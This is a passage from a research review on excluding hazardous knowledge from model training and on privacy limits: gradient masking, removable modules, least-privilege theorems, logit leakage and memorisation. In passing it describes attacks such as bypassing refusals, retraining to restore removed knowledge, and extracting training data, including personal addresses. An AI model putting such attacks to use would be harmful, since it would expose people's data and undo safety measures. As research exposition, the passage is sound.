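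To control the labelling errors exactly, the researchers trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep out the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.7 per cent, the leakage. For filtering, leakage is always 100 per cent, because the model trains as usual on any text the filter misses.

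Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent in this model even when 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. The researchers also measured how much each kind of text changed each part of the network. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the Spanish part, as absorption predicts. But it changed the remaining weights nearly as much as English did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

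The second experiment with Selective Gradient Masking trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to keep out. Labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which gives each article one main topic, so articles labelled as medicine or the environment still contained plenty of biology. The experiment compared the method with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, Selective Gradient Masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter.

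The method needed about 5 to 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general performance. That is a modest increase for a developer who distrusts the labels. A developer with nearly perfect labels would do better to filter, because filtering harms the retain domain less.

### Removable modules

Some users have good reasons to want the excluded knowledge. A vaccine laboratory needs virology, and a security company needs to understand attacks. To serve both of them and everyone else, a developer that uses filtering has to train a separate model for each combination of subjects.

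*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way around this. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network, next to a large core that is always on. When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the core always learns, and a random module occasionally runs alongside it so that the core works equally well with or without one. When the model is in use, the developer leaves on the modules a customer is allowed to use and switches off the rest.

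The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four sensitive domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain made up about 0.25 per cent of the training text. The goal was to produce five versions of the model, one with none of the domains and four with one each. Filtering required five training runs, while GRAM required only one and gave about the same results on the core, the retained domain and the removed ones. Modules can be turned on in any combination, so four modules give 16 possible versions. Performance on a retained domain did not drop when other modules were also on.

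Roland and colleagues measure knowledge with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model of the same size did 60 per cent of the way through its training. When they labelled only half the data, the average ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so GRAM removed more knowledge. These ratios are not directly comparable with the slowdown of 7,000, because Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with much smaller ordinary ones, whereas Roland and colleagues compare each model with an earlier stage of one ordinary model.

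The researchers also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, both GRAM and filtering fell further behind ordinary models on the removed domains but stayed close on everything else. The researchers suggest that a small model's progress on virology is mostly progress in general English, which it can learn from any text, while a large model's progress depends more on virology texts. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did better on its retained domain than expected from the trend. The researchers attribute this to their settings and mark the value they would have expected on their graph. They ran the two largest sizes only once each, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether this explanation is right.

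A simpler method, which trains a core model on filtered text and then adds a small set of extra weights for each domain, did almost as well as GRAM. GRAM was better when several domains were turned on together and when labels were missing. A developer with complete labels and one domain per customer might reasonably choose the simpler method.

### Stand-ins and small models

All these experiments are some distance from the problem they are meant to solve:

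| Study | Knowledge kept out | Largest model (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Stories about forests; virology | 0.7 billion |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish; biology | 254 million |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion |

The stand-ins, such as medicine and Spanish, probably make the task look easier than it is, because they are large subjects with their own vocabulary, while the knowledge a developer most wants to exclude is a small part of a useful science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours. Roland and colleagues concede that no method may be able to separate dangerous abilities from desirable ones where the two overlap heavily. Shilov and colleagues add that their forget domain made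 up nearly 4 per cent of the text, probably a much larger share than real hazardous material does.

Some language models learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and someone could misuse them to help design a pathogen. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on this hazard by leaving viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much.

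But the effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, on which the unfiltered models did best. For the influenza family, filtering made almost no difference to the mutation predictions. A developer who checked only the average could wrongly conclude that filtering had kept knowledge of influenza out of the model.

The other open question is whether these methods will keep working as models grow. The results so far are encouraging, since all five studies tested several sizes or scaled up their method, and none found that filtering or routing weakened with size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could still reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or from material a user supplies. They also relied on labels from models far more capable than the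 ones they trained, which the developer of the world's most capable model could not do.

Most of the evidence also comes from measuring models' loss on text. Rathi and Radford used exams as well, but none of these studies measured whether a model could help with a harmful project. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. *Deep Ignorance* and later studies have tested how well these kinds of methods withstand deliberate retraining, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to improve that resistance by training models against medical text.

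Some researchers reject exclusion altogether. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share so many concepts that removing one damages the other. It proposes putting a marker before each hazardous sentence in the training data, so that the model learns both the material and which questions to refuse. This keeps more science in the model but loses the main advantage of exclusion, because anyone who gets past the refusals can still get the hazardous knowledge.

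Even methods that work well face a political objection. *Position* (2026) points out that a tool for removing weapons knowledge can also remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Someone who filters a public dataset can influence the models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Having models learn everything by default gives some protection, since developers then need a reason for each exclusion, but only if they publish what they exclude.

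### What developers say about their own filtering

AI companies publish little about this filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material among what the company filtered from its training data. It calls this filtering an additional layer of defence and says that most of the effective work happens after the main training, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

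OpenAI reused those filters in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says only that the company removed "certain harmful data" in these fields. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half. Neither gives the total amount removed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that tests found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective. They suspect that success depends on details of the method, which model cards tend to omit.

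In August 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it used a classifier to remove text about weapons of mass destruction from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while scores for general knowledge, code and prose held steady. Anthropic calls this a 33 per cent reduction relative to chance. If guessing scores 25 per cent, as it does on four-option questions, filtering cut the model's small lead over guessing by a third. The result shows that filtering out a real hazard need not harm other abilities, but the unfiltered model scored too low on the harmful-knowledge test for the experiment to show much more.

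Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular open-weight model families from 2025, taking the most downloaded from each organisation. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 covered it in one to three sentences, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. DeepSeek-R1 was among the four whose documentation didn't mention it. Some of the six described later stages of training rather than the main one, where filtering probably matters most. Developers who didn't mention filtering may still have done it, but outsiders can't check.

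Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, which learns from genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the data for ESM3-open leaves out a large set of viral proteins. These developers can name what they left out because biologists already classify sequences by species, but there is no similar catalogue of dangerous text.

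The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, including categories of personal data "unnecessary for the training objective". The quoted phrase is the language of data minimisation. The developer applied that principle to personal data but left filters for individual harms to future models.

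## Can a representation serve one task and reveal nothing else?

A developer who filters virology out of training data knows what to look for, but private details in a model's input are much harder to list. A photograph of a face shows the person's race, approximate age, mood and identity, and someone who lets a service check one of these may want to keep the rest private. Sceptics argue that no useful representation can hide everything except the answer to its task. They first relied on experiments, and since 2024 they have also cited a theorem.

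### Overlearning

In a design called model partitioning, a phone runs the first layers of a network on a photograph and sends only the resulting representation to a company's server, which runs the remaining layers. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) tested how much the company could still find out about the photograph.

One of Song and Shmatikov's networks learned to tell men from women using a set of 23,000 small photographs. To imitate a prying company, they passed photographs labelled by race through the network and trained a second network to predict race from the representations. The second network was right for 62 per cent of new faces, compared with 43 per cent for always guessing the most common race. Race and gender were almost uncorrelated in these data, so knowing a person's race hardly helped with the task. The result barely changed when everyone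 in the gender classifier's training data was the same race. Song and Shmatikov use the term "overlearning" for cases like this, where a representation trained for one task also reveals attributes unrelated to it.

They then tried to hide the attribute, which they call censoring, in two ways. Adversarial censoring adds an opponent network that tries to guess the attribute, and rewards the main network for doing its task while making the opponent fail. Information-based censoring adds a penalty on I(Z;S) to the information bottleneck, where S is the attribute to hide. In the last three columns below, the first figure is accuracy on the task and the second is the attacker's accuracy on the hidden attribute, both in per cent:

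| Task, and attribute to hide | Guessing the attribute | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender; race | 43 | 90 / 62 | 90 / 53 | 88 / 53 |
| Gender; which of 500 people | 1 | 99 / 34 | 98 / 30 | 98 / 11 |
| Indoors or outdoors; type of scene | 1 | 91 / 31 | 91 / 13 | 90 / 2 |
| Age of a tweet's author; which author | 7 | 76 / 38 | 58 / 34 | not reported |

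Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes. Their results on tweets support this conclusion, since adversarial censoring made the model much worse at its task and the attacker only slightly worse at naming authors. But on scenes, information-based censoring reduced the attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing and lowered the model's own accuracy by less than two points. They also trained a network to convert censored representations back into uncensored ones. This raised the attack's accuracy on race from 53 to 59 per cent after adversarial censoring, but on scenes only from 2 to 3 per cent after information-based censoring. Censoring is therefore unreliable and sometimes makes the model much worse at its task, but it does not always fail. It also requires a list of attributes to hide and training examples of each.

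Overlearning may occur because different tasks rely on similar features. The early layers of a network trained to recognise gender were very similar to those of a network trained to recognise race. The attack alone cannot show that training put the information in the representation, because even an untrained network can pass on much of its input. Song and Shmatikov found better evidence by retraining a gender classifier to identify people, using a dataset only 4 per cent as large as the original. The retrained classifier did 15 percentage points better than a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset, so learning about gender had evidently helped it to learn about identity. On medical records, however, retraining gave no consistent advantage.

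Newer models also reveal attributes that nobody trained them to recognise. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five general-purpose models of brain scans. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the models' representations with 68 to 95 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models that revealed most about sex were not always the ones that made it easiest to match two scans of the same patient, so reducing one privacy risk may leave the other in place.

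These results do not show that a model uses the extra information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained language models on tasks that did or did not depend on a grammatical property, such as a verb's tense. Classifiers could recover the property from the models' representations about equally well in both cases. Whether a model uses the information matters to a researcher explaining its decisions, but not to a patient whose representation reaches an insurer, because the insurer can use the information regardless.

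### Two definitions of least privilege

Experiments can show that particular methods fail, but not that every method must fail. To prove a more general result, Stadler and colleagues first had to define least privilege exactly. They measure leakage by how much a representation raises the chance that an attacker's best guess about an attribute is correct. Doubling that chance, for example from 10 to 20 per cent, counts as one bit.

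Their unconditional definition covers every attribute S except the task label Y:

Pr[guess S correctly from Z] ÷ Pr[guess S correctly without Z] ≤ 2^γ

γ is the most leakage, in bits, that the developer will accept. At γ = 0, the representation Z must not improve the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, and at γ = 1 it may at most double that chance.

This definition is too strict to be useful. If the task is to detect smiles, then "smiling, except in this one photograph" is technically a different attribute, and any good smile detector will reveal it. People who use a smile detector accept that the provider will learn whether they are smiling and anything that can be inferred from that.

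Stadler and colleagues use the term "fundamental leakage" for what the label itself reveals about other attributes. In a set of about 13,000 photographs of faces, for example, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so a system that revealed only this label would also reveal something about gender. The researchers point out that providers rarely explain this to users and could not list every attribute that is correlated with a label. Providers could, however, test for the most sensitive ones.

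The conditional definition allows fundamental leakage and limits only what the representation adds to it:

Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] ÷ Pr[guess S correctly from Y] ≤ 2^γ

This must hold for every attribute S. At γ = 0 it agrees with Fischer's Minimum Necessary Information.

### Why usefulness implies leakage

The theorem assumes that every label has at least a small chance of being right for every input. This is reasonable when labels are subjective or contain mistakes. For example, two people may disagree about whether someone in a photograph is smiling, or an annotator may click the wrong button.

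Under this assumption, a representation whose leakage is at most γ cannot have usefulness above γ. The result holds for both definitions of least privilege and any training method. Usefulness can be measured as the mutual information I(Y;Z) or as the gain in accuracy, calculated in the same way as leakage. For example, a representation that raises accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent has log₂(90/50) = 0.85 bits of usefulness, so at least one attribute must leak 0.85 bits or more.

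The proof uses a quantity called maximal leakage, which Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, developed for cases where a designer does not know what an eavesdropper wants. Someone who can observe only the timing of keystrokes, for instance, may be trying to guess a password or to identify the typist. Maximal leakage is the largest gain an attacker can make on any attribute of the input, including attributes that depend partly on chance. There are infinitely many of these, but the answer has a short formula:

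maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x)

For each possible representation z, the formula finds the input x most likely to produce it, then adds up those probabilities. The proof has three steps:

1. The label is one of the things an attacker could try to guess from the representation. Usefulness therefore cannot exceed maximal leakage.
2. Telling the attacker the label would normally rule out some inputs, so the formula would have fewer inputs to search and might give a smaller result. Here no label rules out any input, so the result stays the same.
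3. The conditional definition requires that result to be at most γ. Usefulness must therefore also be at most γ.

In the noisy coin example, the label matches the coin flip A nine times in ten, and the representation is A. Suppose the attacker wants to know which person an input came from. For each label there are ten equally likely people, nine whose flip matches the label and one whose flip doesn't. Given the label, the more likely value of A therefore corresponds to nine people and the less likely value to one.

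An attacker who knows only the label guesses the person correctly 10 per cent of the time. With the representation, the attacker also learns the value of A. Nine times in ten, A matches the label, which leaves nine candidates and a one-in-nine chance. Otherwise A differs from the label and only one person fits, so the guess is always right. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 20 per cent, double the chance from the label alone, so the representation leaks one bit.

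| Representation | Leakage in bits | Usefulness, by accuracy | Usefulness, by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| A, but wrong one time in ten | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blurring the representation reduces both leakage and usefulness. Under the theorem's assumption, leakage reaches zero only when the representation contains no information about the input.

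Least privilege can preserve more accuracy than local differential privacy at the same setting, but it protects people only on average, while local differential privacy protects each person. Local differential privacy limits how much any change to a person's input can alter the probability of each representation. Stadler and colleagues prove that a representation with local differential privacy at level γ also satisfies least privilege at level γ, and that the same upper limit on usefulness applies to both. They conclude that least privilege lacks the accuracy advantage some researchers had hoped for. The coin example suggests that this conclusion is too strong. At γ = 1, least privilege allows the model to report A exactly, with a usefulness of 0.85 bits, while local differential privacy allows it to report A correctly only two times in three, with a usefulness of 0.34 bits.

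### Leakage in practice

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute could be as artificial as the one in the coin example. Stadler and colleagues therefore tested ordinary attributes. They chose 12 labels from the photographs of faces, such as "smiling", "oval face" and "heavy makeup", and trained networks to predict them. For each task, they measured how well an attacker who could see the network's last hidden layer could guess the other labels, compared with an attacker who knew only the correct answer to the task.

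For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the representation's usefulness. Networks trained to detect smiles made it easier to tell whether a person was white, and networks trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender. When the researchers censored the attribute that leaked most, another attribute still leaked more than that limit.

The pattern held for a different type of network and for hospital records. On census data, two of the four sensitive attributes tested exceeded the limit. This is good evidence that real networks leak recognisable attributes, not only contrived ones. However, the researchers did not test an information bottleneck, only ordinary training and two kinds of censoring. Song and Shmatikov's success with the scenes suggests a bottleneck might have done better.

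### How far the theorem reaches

Perfect least privilege is possible when the label is a fixed function of the input. For example, a phone can use a customer's date of birth to check whether they are over 18 and send only "yes" or "no". The representation is then the label itself and reveals nothing more. The theorem does not apply to the many checks of this kind that follow an exact rule.

The theorem applies whenever there is any doubt about the label. Suppose the coin's label is wrong once in a million. The worst-case attribute then has a million equally likely values for each label, and the representation doubles the attacker's chance of guessing it, from one in a million to two in a million, so the maximal leakage is still one bit. Fischer's surplus, I(X;Z|Y), falls from 0.47 bits in the original example to about 0.00002. Maximal leakage can therefore be large even when hardly anyone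 would care about the risk.

The result also depends on defining the task as the correct label rather than the model's prediction. In the coin example, A is the best possible prediction of the label, so even a service that returned only its best guess would violate the definition. If the user agrees to reveal the prediction, the task becomes a fixed function of the input and perfect least privilege is possible again. The prediction may still reveal something sensitive, as the "attractive" label does. But model partitioning requires the phone to send something like a hidden layer of 256 numbers, which reveals far more than a single prediction.

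Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that a definition covering fewer attributes, such as only those an attacker could efficiently identify, might allow a better trade-off. In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) take a related approach. They would let a system disclose low-entropy features, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, while hiding high-entropy ones, which are much harder to guess. They prove that this can give meaningful protection against a large class of attackers, whatever those attackers already believe. This standard seems sensible for names and addresses, but it helps less with race or gender, which have few possible values and can be very sensitive.

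Hiding one named attribute is much easier than hiding all of them. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives conditions under which a system can remove every trace of an attribute and keep all the other information in a representation. Suppose four representations are equally likely, two for men and two for women. The system can assign one code to one man's and one woman's representation, and a second code to the other two. The code keeps one of the two original bits of information and reveals nothing about gender.

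On real data, the same method hid people's religion in representations of online comments better than earlier methods did, with little effect on a classifier that detects toxic comments. This is useful to a company that must not consider religion, but the method is designed to preserve everything else, so a developer who wants to hide more has to specify each additional attribute.

The theorem also doesn't address whether a model must acquire dangerous skills. A smile detector that reveals race threatens privacy, but revealing race doesn't help it explain how to culture a pathogen. Developers can still leave virology papers out of the training data. So although the theorem is a serious objection to least privilege as a guarantee of privacy, it does little to weaken the safety argument for models that know less.

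Song and Shmatikov's retraining experiment is more relevant to safety because it shows that features learned for one task can make another task easier to learn. They infer that nobody can list everything a model has learned, and advise regulators to control how people use models instead. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose purpose limitation, which would do roughly that.

### What a one-word answer gives away

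General-purpose models have no single label to protect, because users can ask about anything in an image. In *What do your logits know?*, researchers at Apple tested how much information about an image remains available when a model answers only one question about it. They gave computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured objects to three vision-language models, which process both images and text. They then asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?"

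They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict features of the image from three sources: the model's internal state, its two highest output scores, and larger sets of scores. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before choosing the next word. In this test the top two scores belonged to "yes" and "no". The table shows the probes' accuracy, in per cent, for LLaVA-7B, a model with about seven billion weights:

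| Feature of the image | Guessing | Internal state | Top two scores | Roughly 30 to 40 scores | Only the 20 highest per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12 | 81 | 14 | 78 | 56 |
| Its material | 50 | 80 | 52 | 67 | 60 |
| Its size | 50 | 85 | 55 | 70 | 71 |
| Type of blur or noise added to the image | 33 | 100 | 49 | 83 | 81 |

The internal state held nearly everything the researchers looked for, while the top two scores held very little. Across the three models, probes using the top two scores identified the type of noise between 37 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. This is weaker than the researchers' claim that the two scores are enough to predict the noise with high accuracy, which would have made sense because noise often changed the models' answers from "yes" to "no".

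A few dozen scores revealed much more. Some of this came from the question, since a question about a blue sphere already gives the model the word "blue". But the probes could also predict colours, materials and sizes that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately. With several hundred scores, they could detect whether an ordinary photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. They were right at least 90 per cent of the time for all three models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The top two scores gave no information about whether a person was present.

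The last column of the table shows the probes' accuracy when they were given only the 20 highest scores for each answer, which is what some commercial services show customers. This limit made the probes less accurate but did not make them useless. For the person in the photograph, their accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. An attacker would not need much data, since probes trained on as few as 100 queries did better than guessing, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 queries.

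In theory, the full set of scores could reveal even more. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues from internal states to output probabilities. A language model's exact probabilities for the next token would then almost certainly identify the entire prompt. Rounding the probabilities can break this guarantee, and a service could also return only the chosen word. Even then, the Apple researchers warn, an attacker could estimate the scores by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. The attack would be much slower, though, because rare words would take a great many attempts to measure.

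## Must an accurate model memorise irrelevant details?

A service that returns one word instead of a hidden layer protects the person in a photograph that a user submits, but not the people in the training data, because the model's weights may hold details about them. The sceptics' second argument is that, for some natural tasks, every accurate model must store details of its training examples that are irrelevant to the task, regardless of the network's design or how the developer trains it.

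### Rare examples

Image classifiers often fit their training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains this by how data are distributed. The class "bird" consists of many smaller groups, such as herons in flight or sparrows behind leaves. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Any dataset will therefore contain many singletons, each the only example of its group.

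Suppose one of 50,000 training photographs shows a bird from behind in fog. If the other photographs give no clue to its label, the model can get similar pictures right only by memorising this one. Memorising it is worthwhile if such pictures make up one in 50,000 of those the model will later classify, but almost worthless if they make up one in 50 million. A single example doesn't show which is the case, so a learning algorithm has to memorise the useless one-off examples along with the useful ones or lose accuracy.

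Feldman measures how far a model has memorised a label by comparing two probabilities: that the model gets the label right after training on the example, and that it does so after training on everything else. If these are 95 and 10 per cent, the score is 0.85. He then proves that, on average,

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected share of future data that comes from a group seen once. In his numerical example, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 possible groups, and the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17 per cent of the examples are then singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that guessed the singletons' labels among ten classes would get nine-tenths of them wrong. That adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15 per cent.

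*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested the theory on real networks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports that studies of images and text support the theory, but finds it unclear how far the theorems apply to typical datasets. If Feldman is right, Fischer's experiment with random labels looks less reassuring, because a penalty that stops a network from memorising a random label may also stop it from learning a rare but correct one.

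### Keeping the whole example

A label is only a few bits, and "this is a bird" reveals little about whoever took the photograph. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved a stronger result, about the examples themselves, in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* In one of their tasks, each example is a string of *d* binary features and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a few features, and coin flips determine the rest. The algorithm is given *n* labelled examples, but not which features each cluster fixes, and must produce a model that identifies the cluster of a new example.

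Take a cluster with eight features that fixes the third and sixth at 1. The table shows what an algorithm could work out as examples arrive:

| Examples so far | Newest example | Features that might be fixed | Irrelevant ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 | All eight | 6 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 3, 6 | 0 |

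After one example, the model can't tell which two of the eight features are fixed. A new member of the cluster will match that example on both fixed features and on an average of three of the other six, for a total of five. An unrelated string will match on an average of four. The model can best detect this small difference by counting matches across all eight features. If it kept only four, it would keep an average of one of the two fixed features, which would cut the expected difference from one match to half a match. The random variation would shrink by a smaller proportion, so the model would make more mistakes. The most accurate model therefore stores the whole example, although six of its eight bits are noise.

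Brown and colleagues measure the noise a model stores with

I(X;M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M,P)

Here X is the whole training set instead of a single input, M is the trained model, and P is a full description of the clusters. An observer who knows P knows that the third and sixth features are 1, but is uncertain about the other six bits of the first example. If the model has stored that example, an observer who also has the model knows all six. The model therefore has 6 bits of excess memorisation, which is information about this example beyond what the model could hold about the cluster.

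The theorem applies to large datasets with as many clusters as examples. Any algorithm whose error rate is within ten percentage points of the best achievable must have I(X;M | P) = Ω(*nd*), which means the model must hold at least a constant fraction of the *nd* bits in the training set, all of it irrelevant to the task. About 37 per cent of the examples are singletons, and the proof can cover at most 72 per cent of their bits, so the fraction it guarantees is at most about a quarter. The researchers conjecture that the model must actually hold nearly all the information about the singletons. They proved a result of that kind for another task, predicting the next symbol of a noisy string.

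With 1,000 clusters and 10,000 features, each cluster in the theorem fixes only about 300 features, so nearly everything in an example is noise. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on artificial data of this kind and attacked them using only queries. One simple attack searched for the input that the model assigned most confidently to a given cluster. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97 per cent of the singletons' bits.

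This is awkward for least privilege, since unique examples from small groups are often the most sensitive data in a collection. But the theorem depends on how little information the algorithm starts with. If it were given P, it could ignore the data and store nothing about them. The theorem's clusters also have nothing in common, so learning about one doesn't help identify which features matter in another, whereas real groups overlap. A model trained on thousands of bird photographs can learn that the sky in the background rarely matters, and can apply this to a species that appears only once in its training data. Brown and colleagues believe that a weaker theorem would hold for related groups, but they have not proved one. Their result is a good reason to doubt that better training methods alone can always remove irrelevant details, but it is much less informative about how many bits a real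 model needs.

### How more examples reduce the requirement

In the eight-feature example, the irrelevant features dropped out as more members of the cluster arrived. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly this happens. In Brown's task, the excess memorisation that accuracy requires falls about fourfold with each further example. Each example halves the number of random features that still appear fixed. A larger share of the remaining features therefore matters, so the model needs a smaller sample of them.

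The requirement falls more slowly when a cluster influences every feature slightly instead of fixing a few. In this version, the model has to tell members of one cluster from unrelated points. The proof goes roughly as follows for *d* = 10,000, ignoring constants:

1. To beat guessing by a clear margin, the model must hold about one bit of information about a new member of the cluster.
2. It can get that information only through the training examples, and a new member's features have a correlation of only about 1/100 with those of any one example.
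3. Each bit the model holds about a single example therefore provides at most (1/100)², or 1/10,000, of a bit about the new member. The model needs about 10,000 bits.
4. With *n* examples, much of the noise averages out and each bit is worth about *n* times as much. The model needs about 10,000/*n* bits.

The required excess memorisation is thus on the order of *d*/*n*. It is about 10,000 bits for one example and about 100 bits in total for a hundred examples, or about one bit for each of the hundred.

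A simple method gets close to this minimum by averaging the training examples and keeping only *d*/*n* of the averaged features, or 100 features for 100 examples. Feldman and colleagues proved that this works for up to roughly √*d* examples. In a version with binary features, the requirement drops almost to zero once there are somewhat more examples than that.

More data help only when they add examples of groups the dataset already covers. Suppose a dataset has a million clusters with about 14 examples of each. It has hardly any singletons, so Brown's theorem no longer gives a meaningful bound. But the model must still memorise a good deal about each cluster, and Feldman and colleagues show that the total remains close to *nd*, up to logarithmic factors. A web crawl that keeps adding new rare subjects may behave similarly.

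### Collecting more data to retain less

These results conflict with a simple reading of data minimisation, that using fewer records protects privacy better. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a rare disease from 10,000 measurements per patient. If it trains a model on one patient's record, an accurate model may have to store most of that record. If it trains on a hundred patients, the model could store about one bit per patient. The first design uses fewer records, but its model could reveal far more about the patient in it.

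Storing a hundred records puts a hundred people at risk from a thief, while training a model on one record puts that person at risk from anyone who can query the model. The hospital could reduce both risks by collecting a hundred records, training the model on them, and then deleting them. Reducing these risks is a privacy reason to collect more records, but it would not automatically satisfy the legal test of necessity.

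Stopping rules based on performance don't account for this reason to collect more data. In Feldman and colleagues' version of the problem, a single example is enough for an error rate of 1 per cent. A rule like Shanmugam's, which stops when accuracy levels off, would end collection at the point where the model has to memorise most. A better rule would also require testing what the trained model retains, because the theorem shows only that an accurate model with little excess memorisation exists. Ordinary gradient descent may produce a model that stores much more.

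### What language models retain

Morris and colleagues found that a language model can memorise at most about 3.6 bits per weight. They mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, which is far too little to hold a quarter of its training data. Either text has much more shared structure than Brown's clusters, or such models fall well short of the best possible accuracy on rare material, and probably both are true.

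Other experiments give different capacities. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per weight using random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits. The figure depends on the task and on how long training lasts. It depends much less on the precision with which each weight is stored, since doubling the precision raised the estimate by Morris and colleagues only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

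In real text, memorisation is hard to separate from general knowledge. A model can complete "2 + 2 =" without having stored that line. Morris and colleagues therefore compare how well a model predicts a passage with how well a larger reference model, trained on much more text, predicts it. They count only the model's advantage over the reference model as unintended memorisation. They found that this memorisation grew with the dataset until the model reached its capacity, then fell as the model learned general patterns instead. This agrees with the theory that more data can reduce what a model holds about each example.

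A model with a low average can still store some passages word for word. Feldman and colleagues cite an attack on the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The attack's designers estimated that they could extract at least 0.852 per cent of the model's training data, and the text they extracted included personal addresses.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how such passages get into the weights. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They compared memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur five times or fewer, and with similar passages that the model had not memorised.

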